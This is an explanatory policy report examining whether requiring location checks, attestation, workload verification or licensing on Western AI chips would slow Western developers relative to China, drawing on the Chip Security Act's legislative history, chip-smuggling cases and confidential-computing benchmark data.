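# Would governing only Western AI chips handicap Western developers in a race with China?

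## What is the objection, and which chip features is it about?

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. These multiplications make up most of the work of both training and running an AI model. The leading developers link such chips into very large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

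Very few firms can supply hardware on that scale. Nvidia, in California, dominates the design of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds essential machines for the factories. AI is easier to regulate through chips than through data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because each chip has to be made, shipped and installed. Since the key firms are in the United States or allied countries, Western governments are the ones able to regulate AI this way.

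The rules at issue would require each advanced chip to have a *hardware-enabled mechanism*. This is a feature in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or its server that reports, verifies or limits where the chip works or what it does. A *governed* chip is one legally required to have such a feature. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, also design AI chips, and Western governments have little power to impose the requirement on those. Washington can set conditions on Nvidia's exports, but not on a chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese cloud company buys.

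The objection is that if the features reduce speed, add expense or cause delays, and only Western chips have them, then Western governments are slowing their own side in a race with China. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the feature.

### Four kinds of feature

**Location verification** is the mildest. It establishes where a chip is and nothing about what the chip is doing. The usual method is to time a message. A server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature ties the answer to one particular chip. Since no signal outruns light, the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

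distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the server. In optical fibre light travels at roughly two thirds of that speed, and the same 10 milliseconds then mean about 1,000 km. (The larger figure is the safe one to rely on, since a radio link through the air is faster than fibre.)

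Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chips are meant to be in a data centre just across the strait in Malaysia. Sanya, at the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

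Congestion, detours and relays through other computers all add delay, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one may mean either a smuggled chip or a bad connection. Locating a chip precisely enough is harder near a border. Each millisecond of round trip corresponds to 150 km, and Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip in China. That leaves the chip almost no time to compute its signature. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a cheap computer beside the landmark can then answer for a chip that is elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering as an unsolved problem for all mechanisms of this kind.

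With **attestation**, the hardware produces a signed statement of which chip it is and what software it is running. In a typical design, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware at start-up and signs it with its key. An outsider then checks the signed fingerprint against the maker's list of genuine chips and approved firmware versions. The owner discloses more than a location, but nothing about the data or the model.

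**Verification of workloads** means checking what the chips are computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that would let a developer prove to an outsider how much computing a training run used, which data went into it or which training techniques it employed, ideally without exposing the model. Such proofs could be used to check reports like those required by a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. It obliged developers to tell the government about any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the government had little more than their word to rely on. A related proposal is to encrypt the links between chips so that outsiders can verify how many are working together and, if the law provides for it, cap that number. Much of this would depend on *confidential computing*, a mode that encrypts data and code in use so that even the machine's operator cannot read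 or alter them, while outsiders can still check what is running. This is the first kind of feature that has to work throughout the computation, which is why most of the concern about lost speed is about it.

**Licensing** is the most intrusive of the four kinds. The chip performs its operations only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence, and whoever issues the licences can decline to renew one. The other three kinds produce information for somebody to act on, whereas here the chip itself enforces the restriction. The main drawback may be the risk of disruption rather than any loss of speed. A developer with a hundred thousand licensed chips has to worry about what happens to a months-long training run if a renewal arrives late, or if an attacker or a hostile official gains control of the licensing system. O'Gara and colleagues reserve licensing for cases where the risks warrant it or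 the government trusts the chip's user less.

These four features are at very different stages. O'Gara and colleagues, whose work grew out of a research workshop in August 2024, present workload verification and licensing largely as open questions. Location checks are much closer to use, and they are the only one of the four named in a bill near the end of its passage through Congress.

### The Chip Security Act

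That bill is the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House, S. 1705 in the Senate). It aims to catch *diversion*, the movement of export-controlled chips to places or users not authorised to have them, especially smuggling into China. The bill has changed a good deal since May 2025, and the objection is often about the earliest version. AGORA's *H.R. 3447 Chip Security Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises that version as making location verification a condition of export. By July 2025, a draft filed with the US House of Representatives had widened the definition of a "chip security mechanism" to include physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware.

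The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by the blogger Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the bill's core requirement. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has diverted it. The department chooses the mechanism, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities.

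The fullest statement of the options is in the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It names four:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
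- location verification by timed messages to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not reached a forbidden destination.

In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement about its inventory, backed by proof that it keeps secure control of the chips, not a cryptographic statement from the hardware. So two of the four options need no chip feature, and a third needs only software or firmware. The bill falls either on the lowest rung of the ladder above or outside the ladder altogether.

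Huizenga's text also covers only data-centre chips, not gaming chips, ordinary central processors or network switches. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a closing clause excludes any chip inside the United States. Under the same clause, the text should not be read as an instruction to require features that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

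Supporters slightly overstate what that last passage does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of criticisms of the bill, says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The Act says only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require them, which is not a ban, and a neighbouring line preserves any other enforcement powers the department already has. The passage therefore offers some reassurance, but no guarantee, to a company worried about where the rules might go in ten years.

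Huizenga also wrote a waiver into the text to answer the China objection. The Secretary must assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones, and may waive any of the requirements after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they run against national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with foreign chips that escape the rules and are available in sufficient volume. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, and a waiver can come only after someone has noticed the damage.

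Some of the wording softened between March and June. In the committee version that Rehman quotes, the verification duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", while in Huizenga's June text it applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations the Secretary has yet to write. The final rule in the committee version also includes a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but in the June text the rule "may" include that duty.

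In early December 2026, Congress had not yet settled which of these versions would become law. The Chip Security Act would pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A news item reposted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two bills that directly restrict sales to China, one on advanced chips and one on chipmaking equipment. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that House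 and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that the combined text would follow within days. As of 4 December, Congress had not released it. Faisal describes the provision as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips shipped abroad, which suggests that it still allows a choice of mechanisms.

### Who objects, and on what grounds

The organised opposition comes from the technology industry. In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They argued that nobody had validated chip geolocation at global scale or against determined adversaries, and that a scheme would have to track tens of millions of chips and servers, including many already in circulation. They also argued that many data centres have intermittent internet access or none, so timed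 messages could not reach them, and that hasty features could hurt performance and reliability and open new security holes. The associations doubted the benefit too, because smugglers could evade the checks and Chinese firms could rent the same computing power abroad and use it remotely. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to study feasibility before Congress legislated, and more money for ordinary enforcement in the meantime.

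The Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the core of this objection in March 2026, three weeks before the committee vote. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and predicts that they would undermine trust in American chips and erode the country's lead. The term "on-chip" fits the May 2025 bill much better than the version the committee passed, which a company might satisfy with auditors and an inventory.

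Nvidia's own position has been less clear. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the company privately told Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic backer, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (firms whose business is renting out AI chips) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not refute the complaint about cost, since a company may accept a voluntary scheme of its own design and still dislike a statutory one.

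The industry's argument and the race objection concern harms to different companies. The trade associations speak for companies that sell chips and related technology, and the harm they describe most directly is foreign buyers losing trust and going elsewhere. The race objection is about the companies that use chips to build AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A rule could hurt Nvidia's sales in the Gulf without delaying any American training run, or slow every American cluster without driving away foreign customers. The two harms can be connected, because revenue from foreign sales pays for the design of the next chip, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

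In its strongest form, the objection is that computing power is a main input to AI progress, so the side that gets more of it sooner gets better models. Western developers can do less in a given month if a security feature uses some of each chip's output, delays a new chip while engineers add and test it, or raises the chip's price. The loss recurs with every training run, and a small delay now may grow because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. China bears none of these losses and has every reason to let its rival bear them alone. If the race is close and the stakes are as high as both governments seem to believe, even a modest self-imposed delay is reckless.

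Stated this way, the argument rests on four premises.

1. *The features are costly.* They take computing speed, engineering time or money in amounts worth caring about.
2. *Only Western developers pay.* Chinese developers avoid both these costs and any comparable ones of their own.
3. *The cost is large enough to shift the race.* It changes who reaches an important capability first, or by how much.
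4. *The loss outweighs what the features achieve.*

The objection depends on all of these claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The features might be expensive for Nvidia but add nothing to developers' costs. They might slow only Western developers, but by a few days when the lead is many months. The answers also vary with the feature. A server that exchanges a brief message with each chip a few times a day takes up almost none of the chip's time, whereas encrypting everything that passes between the chips in a cluster is continuous work. Someone can therefore consistently reject the claim of a heavy burden for location checks and accept it for workload verification. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act's information duties would cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a major mandate.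 That comparison leaves out the mechanisms themselves, so it does not settle the question for the Act. The office excluded them because exporters of these chips already need a licence, and the relevant statute does not treat new licence conditions as mandates.

The objection's advocates defend its premise about benefits less often than its other premises, and the bill's backers dispute that premise by appealing to the same race with China. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He reasons that smuggled American chips add to China's computing power, so a feature that stops smuggling widens the American lead even if it has some drawbacks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to senators on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers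 with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reports. The House draft of July 2025 adds a commercial benefit: if chips can show where they are, Washington can safely relax export controls and let partner countries have larger shipments with less paperwork. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case but doubt that governments would relax controls much, since they might need extremely high confidence to do so.

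## Would only Western developers pay?

An AI chip usually involves three kinds of company, and a new rule can impose different costs on each. A *designer* such as Nvidia develops the chip and sells it. A *data-centre owner*, often a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, buys chips by the thousand and rents out time on them. A *developer* such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that time to train models and serve them to customers. Google does all three. If the designer or data-centre owner absorbs a cost without passing it on to developers, that cost does not support the race objection, at least not directly.

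### How a cost reaches the developer

The financial cost may never reach developers. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). So about $25 of every $100 in sales covered production, and the other $75 covered research, overheads, tax and profit. If a security feature made each chip 2% more expensive to produce, it would add about 50 cents per $100 of sales. If Nvidia absorbed that, its margin would fall to 74.3%. If it passed on the full cost, data-centre owners would pay about 0.5% more for chips, and developers' rent would rise by a smaller percentage because it also covers power, buildings and staff.

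Nvidia would probably absorb most of the added production cost while chips are scarce. A seller with spare capacity responds to higher costs by raising its price and selling a little less. When factories are already at full capacity, the price depends on what buyers will pay for a fixed supply, and they will not pay more just because the chip costs more to make. The terms that Washington set in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China suggest that supply is tight. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that exporters must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. However, a seller that has been charging less than buyers would pay could still raise its prices.

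If a feature slows a chip by 3%, the developer gets 97 hours of work from 100 hours of rent. Nvidia or the cloud provider can offer a discount, but the developer can't use the savings to replace the lost computing when there are no spare chips to buy. Because scarcity shields developers from a feature's monetary cost but leaves them exposed to the lost speed, overhead matters much more than price for the race objection.

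### Exported chips, or every chip

The Chip Security Act is one of the lighter proposals. Huizenga's June text exempts chips in the United States, so an American laboratory would lose computing capacity only on its chips abroad. If a fifth of its computing were abroad and the required feature used 2% of each chip's output there, which is far more than a location check needs, the laboratory would lose 0.4% of its total computing.

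Even that figure may be too high. Because American companies may vouch for their own inventories instead, a laboratory that rents from Microsoft in Norway might use chips with no added feature. The Commerce Department may also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, depending on the risk of diversion. If it does, the strictest checks would probably fall on independent data-centre owners in places like Malaysia, who are neither American nor Chinese developers. Tracking is not a new expense for some owners. Google already tracks the location of its in-house chips for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

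The exemption for domestic chips does not fully protect American buyers, because a designer is unlikely to develop separate chips for the domestic and export markets. If the feature is in firmware, American laboratories can leave it off and lose no speed. But if engineers delay a new chip until the feature is ready, every buyer waits, including those the law does not cover. The June text reduces this risk because it does not direct the department to require location checks that need new hardware. It also allows for "enhanced" mechanisms a few years later, and those too would apply only to exports.

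Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would have more effect within the United States, although it concerns customers rather than chip features. The bill, which the House had passed by February 2026, would extend export controls to cloud services. Tang and Tran expect that American providers would have to do more to identify their foreign customers. The burden would fall on the providers and those customers, and hardly at all on American laboratories.

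A licence to operate could change the answer completely. Congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, has wanted one for some time. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he would seek rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. Reuters noted that the start-up lock would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under it, advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

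Foster has not published the bill's text, and who would bear the burden depends on whether it covers chips that stay in the United States, which the summary leaves open. His 2025 plan tied the licence to export controls. A bill on those lines would not affect the chips American laboratories use at home, because those chips need no export licence. If the new bill covers every advanced GPU wherever it is, the laboratories would need licences for their entire fleet. A check at the moment of connection uses very little computing time, so the main burden would be the risk that a fault in the licensing system interrupts their work. A duty to verify workloads on every chip would be a heavier burden, because the overhead would apply to all the computing that an American laboratory does.

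### Western chips in Chinese hands

Chinese developers also run Western chips. They buy some legally, get some from smugglers and rent others in third countries. If a feature is built into those chips, Chinese developers get it too.

In January 2026 Washington began considering applications for legal sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip two generations behind the newest. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the terms would let Chinese companies buy just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Beijing then held up the imports. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the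 electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 were in storage there, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned in November, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the previous quarter and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, whereas China supplied 13% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

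It is hard to say how much of Chinese developers' computing runs on Western chips, because smugglers, their customers and many of the companies that rent computing hide what they do. The H200 figures give a rough idea of the legal part. If Chinese factories make 500,000 comparable chips in 2026 (the top of the range that Tang and Tran's comparison implies), a full million H200s would have made up two thirds of the new high-end chips. In July *The Information* reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in all. With 200,000, the H200 share would be 29%. With 50,000, which may be closer to what had arrived by November, it would be 9%.

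Those shares leave out Chinese companies' large stock of Nvidia chips bought in earlier years. They also leave out more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These are weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules. The Chip Security Act would probably not cover them, because it applies to export-controlled chips and their close equivalents.

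Some chips also reach China illegally. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the two lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act, Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Huizenga, listed recent cases (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). A US official had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which Nvidia may not sell to China. Prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The sponsors were arguing for their bill, and some of these cases are allegations that no court has tested. But according to Reuters' source, sellers in mainland China were operating openly enough by late October to quote more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

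Companies barred by export controls from buying chips can rent time on a cluster in another country, which requires no smuggling. Tang and Tran call this a path of least resistance and note that some companies use intermediaries to hide their identity.

Whether a feature would burden a Chinese developer depends on how the developer gets the chip.

| Source of the computing | Location check | Licence to operate | Workload verification |
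|---|---|---|---|
| Western chip bought legally and used in China | Little effect, since the chip is where it may be | Strong, since the issuer can refuse to renew | Only if Beijing lets outsiders check |
| Western chip smuggled into China | No loss of speed, but a risk to future supply | Strong, unless someone defeats the lock | None, unless the chip will not run without it |
| Western chip rented outside China | None, since the chip has not moved | Depends on the terms for the data-centre owner | The same overhead as for any other tenant |
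| Chinese-designed chip | None | None | None |

Location checks are least useful where the chip is legal. Tang and Tran report that early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is often enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it cannot distinguish ByteDance's data centre from a military laboratory in the same province. Nvidia's existing location software also appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would exclude the H200.

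Smugglers would find a timed message harder to fake than the labels an inspector checks, because the chip must sign its reply with a secret key. The accused Super Micro employees built dummy servers and used hair dryers to move the labels from the real machines onto them to fool auditors. A smuggled chip would still run at full speed, and its user could block the messages. But if a chip stopped answering, investigators would have a reason to look at whoever bought it, and the next shipment would be harder to arrange. Strictly, this is a benefit of the feature rather than a burden that both sides share, and a defender of the Act should not count it as both.

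The burden on Chinese and Western developers comes closest to equal when they rent chips. If confidential computing slows a cluster in Malaysia by 3%, it slows Chinese and American tenants' work equally.

### What Chinese developers already pay

Chinese developers have handicaps that no Western law about chip features created. According to Tang and Tran, Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading domestic line, trail the H200 in software maturity, in how well they work together in large clusters and in performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers tune the whole system around them. The H200, which American data centres are already retiring, has become very expensive in China. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier.

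Beijing adds to the burden on Chinese developers by making them use chips they would not have chosen, to build up its own chip industry. It has reportedly approved some purchases of foreign chips only on the condition that the buyer also purchase domestic ones, in a ratio of 70:30, and has warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they must. According to *The Information*, officials wanted companies to keep their H200s for training and to give Chinese processors priority for *inference*, which means running finished models for users.

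China also regulates AI itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules can delay a launch, but they don't cover research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do little to slow training. Western developers face their own regulations, such as the EU's AI Act.

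China's existing handicaps are a weaker answer to the objection than they may seem. They help explain why American developers are ahead today, so the present lead already reflects them. A new cost that fell only on American developers would reduce that lead even if a Chinese rival were paying triple for its servers. The handicaps do show that Chinese developers are burdened too, and that a 1% or 2% overhead is small by comparison, but they don't make the new cost any less one-sided. It would be less one-sided only if the new rule itself also burdened Chinese developers, as it would on rented chips or if Beijing reacted by turning away more of the Western hardware that its companies want.

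### What happens as Chinese chips improve

One objection is that Chinese developers' use of Western chips is temporary. A Chinese developer that does a third of its work on governed chips bears a third of the overhead, and one that has switched entirely to Huawei bears none. Beijing is pushing for that switch. Tang and Tran expect China to import H200s only until domestic production grows, and they find no sign that the American offer has changed China's plans. They add that closer monitoring gives a country one more reason to rely on its own chips, so a mandate might speed up the switch and leave only Western developers bearing the overhead.

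The timetable also supports the objection. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its basic mechanisms need not be in place until December 2027, and Rehman calculates that the enhanced ones could take about four years from enactment. We should therefore consider the chips that Chinese developers will be using in 2028 or 2030. By then, faster domestic chips may let them avoid the burden of the features with much less of a disadvantage in speed. The United States would then have a smaller lead just as the burden fell more heavily on Western developers than on Chinese ones.

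There is some evidence that Chinese companies won't switch to domestic chips quickly. Orders for 3 million second-rate graphics cards, and a tripled price for an ageing server, suggest that they still badly want Nvidia's hardware. Chip features are also unlikely to have caused the move to domestic chips so far, since Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong before any law required such features. But the objection only requires that Chinese companies switch, whatever the reason.

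If China stopped using Western chips altogether, the damage to American laboratories would depend on the mandate. Under a rule for exported chips, they would still bear the burden only on the chips they use abroad. Under a licence to operate that also covered chips at home, they would bear it on all their chips, while their Chinese rivals would bear none of it.

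## How much computing speed do the features cost?

A feature's *overhead* is the share of useful output that a system loses when the feature is turned on. It ranges from almost nothing for location checks to a third or more in some tests of confidential computing.

### Location checks, attestation and licences

The load of a location check is small and can be estimated from the design. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design outline that draws on interviews with seven professors, proposes that each landmark server time about 20 messages in a row and keep the fastest time. The servers repeat this over hours or days so that one congested connection doesn't get an honest owner suspected of smuggling. An ordinary processor in the same machine handles the exchange, and the AI chip only signs the replies.

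Suppose ten landmarks each send 20 messages, four times a day. The chip then signs 800 replies a day. Suppose also that each signature takes a millisecond and that, as a worst case, the chip can do nothing else in the meantime:

800 × 0.001 seconds = 0.8 seconds a day

0.8 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 0.0009%

Signing would reduce computing speed by about one part in 100,000. If it took ten times as long, the loss would still be under 0.01%. Network traffic would also be small. At a kilobyte in each direction per message, a cluster of 100,000 chips would exchange 160 GB a day, or about 15 megabits a second, which a household broadband line could carry.

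Chips in a training run wait for each other's results, so a pause in one chip can delay the rest. But these delays mostly overlap rather than add up, because the cluster waits only for its slowest chip. Even if the most frequently interrupted chip had to sign ten replies during a ten-second training step, the step would take ten milliseconds longer, or 0.1%.

Commercial software already does something similar. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story, describes customer-installed software that estimates a chip's location from its exchanges with Nvidia's servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration of location timing on H100 chips. Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia software that can track chips for audits, continuously sends readings on temperature,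 power and faults, which is more data than a location check needs. It also has newer chips sign a report on their firmware once a day or on demand. Nvidia says the software's footprint is minimal but gives no figure. Customers use it to find underperforming chips, so they would probably notice if the software itself slowed the chips down.

The firmware report is a form of attestation that works even with confidential computing switched off. When it is on, attestation is typically a single exchange at start-up that adds no delay to later requests, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. A daily licence check would take the chip about as much work as one signed attestation reply.

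The objection that these features slow chips down therefore fails for the Chip Security Act, because the most demanding option the Act names is a location check by software or firmware. The objection could apply only to features that monitor the computation.

### Confidential computing as a stand-in

Nobody can yet measure the overhead of verifying workloads in a large training cluster, because no such system is in use. The closest technology with published benchmarks is confidential computing, which also has to show outsiders which software is running and stop the machine's operator from altering the work. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300).

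The comparison overstates the slowdown from many governance features. Location checks, firmware attestation and licences don't need confidential computing. Even for workload verification, part of the slowdown comes from protecting a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. A developer that owns its machines doesn't need that protection, and an inspector may only want a record of the work that the developer can't falsify. The proposal to count the chips in a cluster by encrypting the links between them would add the slowdown from encrypting the links, but not necessarily the rest.

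Other features would take more computing than confidential computing does. A signed statement of the software does not show how much computing a training run used or which data went into it. An inspector might need records from thousands of chips to establish that, and might need to repeat a sample of the work to check them. Repeating 1% of the work on the same kind of chip would by itself add 1% to the computing required. The benchmarks also measure only speed, not whether the protection holds. A developer trying to hide a training run would have physical access to its own hardware for years, and a design that could withstand that might be slower.

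### Where the slowdown arises

An AI chip runs a model by following a stream of commands from an ordinary processor, the CPU. A command might tell the chip to multiply two tables of numbers or to copy a result back. Producing a single *token* (a word or part of a word) can take hundreds of commands. Data also travels between the CPU and the chip and, when a model is spread over several chips, between those chips.

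Confidential computing is designed on the assumption that data is safe inside each processor but could be intercepted on the wiring between them. A Blackwell system therefore encrypts all data leaving a processor, and the receiving end checks and decrypts it. The AI chip also can't access the CPU's memory directly, as it normally would. Instead, the CPU puts an encrypted copy of the data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the chip collects it from there.

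Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic inside the chip. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI models, on a B300 in confidential mode and got 99.8% of the normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications started by one command took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. The chip's own memory is protected by a barrier rather than encryption, so using it is only slightly slower, although one memory test ran 9% slower.

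Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows the commands in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test on the same B200 machine with the same disks and software, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. A command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds.

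They then built a small program that uses about 181 commands to imitate a language model producing one token. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, the step took 2,644 microseconds normally and 6,358 in confidential mode, or 2.41 times as long. Next they recorded the sequence in advance so the CPU could replay it with a single command. The chip did the same arithmetic, but the step now took 2,500 microseconds normally and 2,589 in confidential mode, or 1.04 times as long.

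Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to the extra 12 microseconds per command, but by their own figures this explains only about 60% of it. An extra 12 microseconds on each of 181 commands adds up to about 2.2 milliseconds, whereas the step took about 3.7 milliseconds longer. Something else must have caused the rest. The explanation fits better for a real model running on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM records the sequence in pieces, which leaves about 185 separate commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, these should add 2.2 milliseconds, and the steps took 2.3 milliseconds longer. Output fell by a third.

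Confidential mode can also leave the chip idle. Normally the CPU copies each new token back in the background while it prepares the chip's next step. In confidential mode the CPU must wait for the copy to finish, so it sends the next commands late. Asad and Grunseid saw this with SGLang, another program for serving models. With 64 requests in progress, the chip was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and output fell by 39%. They then moved the copying to a separate worker so the CPU could keep working. In tests of a larger model with this change, the loss was typically about 1% or less, and at worst 6.5%.

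The features slow work further when it runs on several chips, because the chips have to keep combining their partial results. On four B200s, encryption reduced the capacity of the links between them by 10–18%, and a very short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured a similar delay of 10–15 microseconds per exchange on the B300. But they found nearly the same delay on the H200, where confidential mode leaves these links unencrypted. They conclude that most of the delay comes from preparation in the chip's firmware rather than encryption.

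Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, attribute the remaining slowdown to encryption and think software can't remove it. If Verma and Drean are right, Nvidia may be able to reduce it by changing its firmware. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the switch that connects the chips from adding up their partial results in transit, so the chips have to do the adding themselves and more data crosses the links.

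Asad and Grunseid found that the chips drew the same power or slightly less in confidential mode, because they spent more time waiting. The mode also reserved 0.7 GB of a chip's 183 GB of memory.

### What the benchmarks found

The published percentages aren't directly comparable, because some researchers divide the lost speed by the normal speed, some divide it by the slower speed, and others report the extra time. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report a gap of 16.7% for a chip that handled 1.54 requests a second normally and 1.32 in confidential mode. As a share of normal speed, the loss is 14%, and their full range of 11.5–20.2% becomes 10–17%. They tested two models of different sizes on one H100, kept a fixed number of requests in progress at each level of load, and averaged three trials per level.

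In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues also used a single H100, rented from Microsoft's cloud. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and varied the number of requests and the length of the prompts. The loss of speed shrank from about 8% to 4% as both increased.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that ran in turn on one H100, so the machine had to keep loading them through the encrypted link. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so using the mode reduced throughput by 31–41%.

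The table gives each result as a share of normal throughput.

| Benchmark | Hardware | Task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to 8 B200s | Inference, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Inference, stock software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10–12%, or 19% with 8-bit numbers |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Inference, optimised software | 1–7.5% |
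| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Inference, mostly default software | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference under load | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference | 4–8% |
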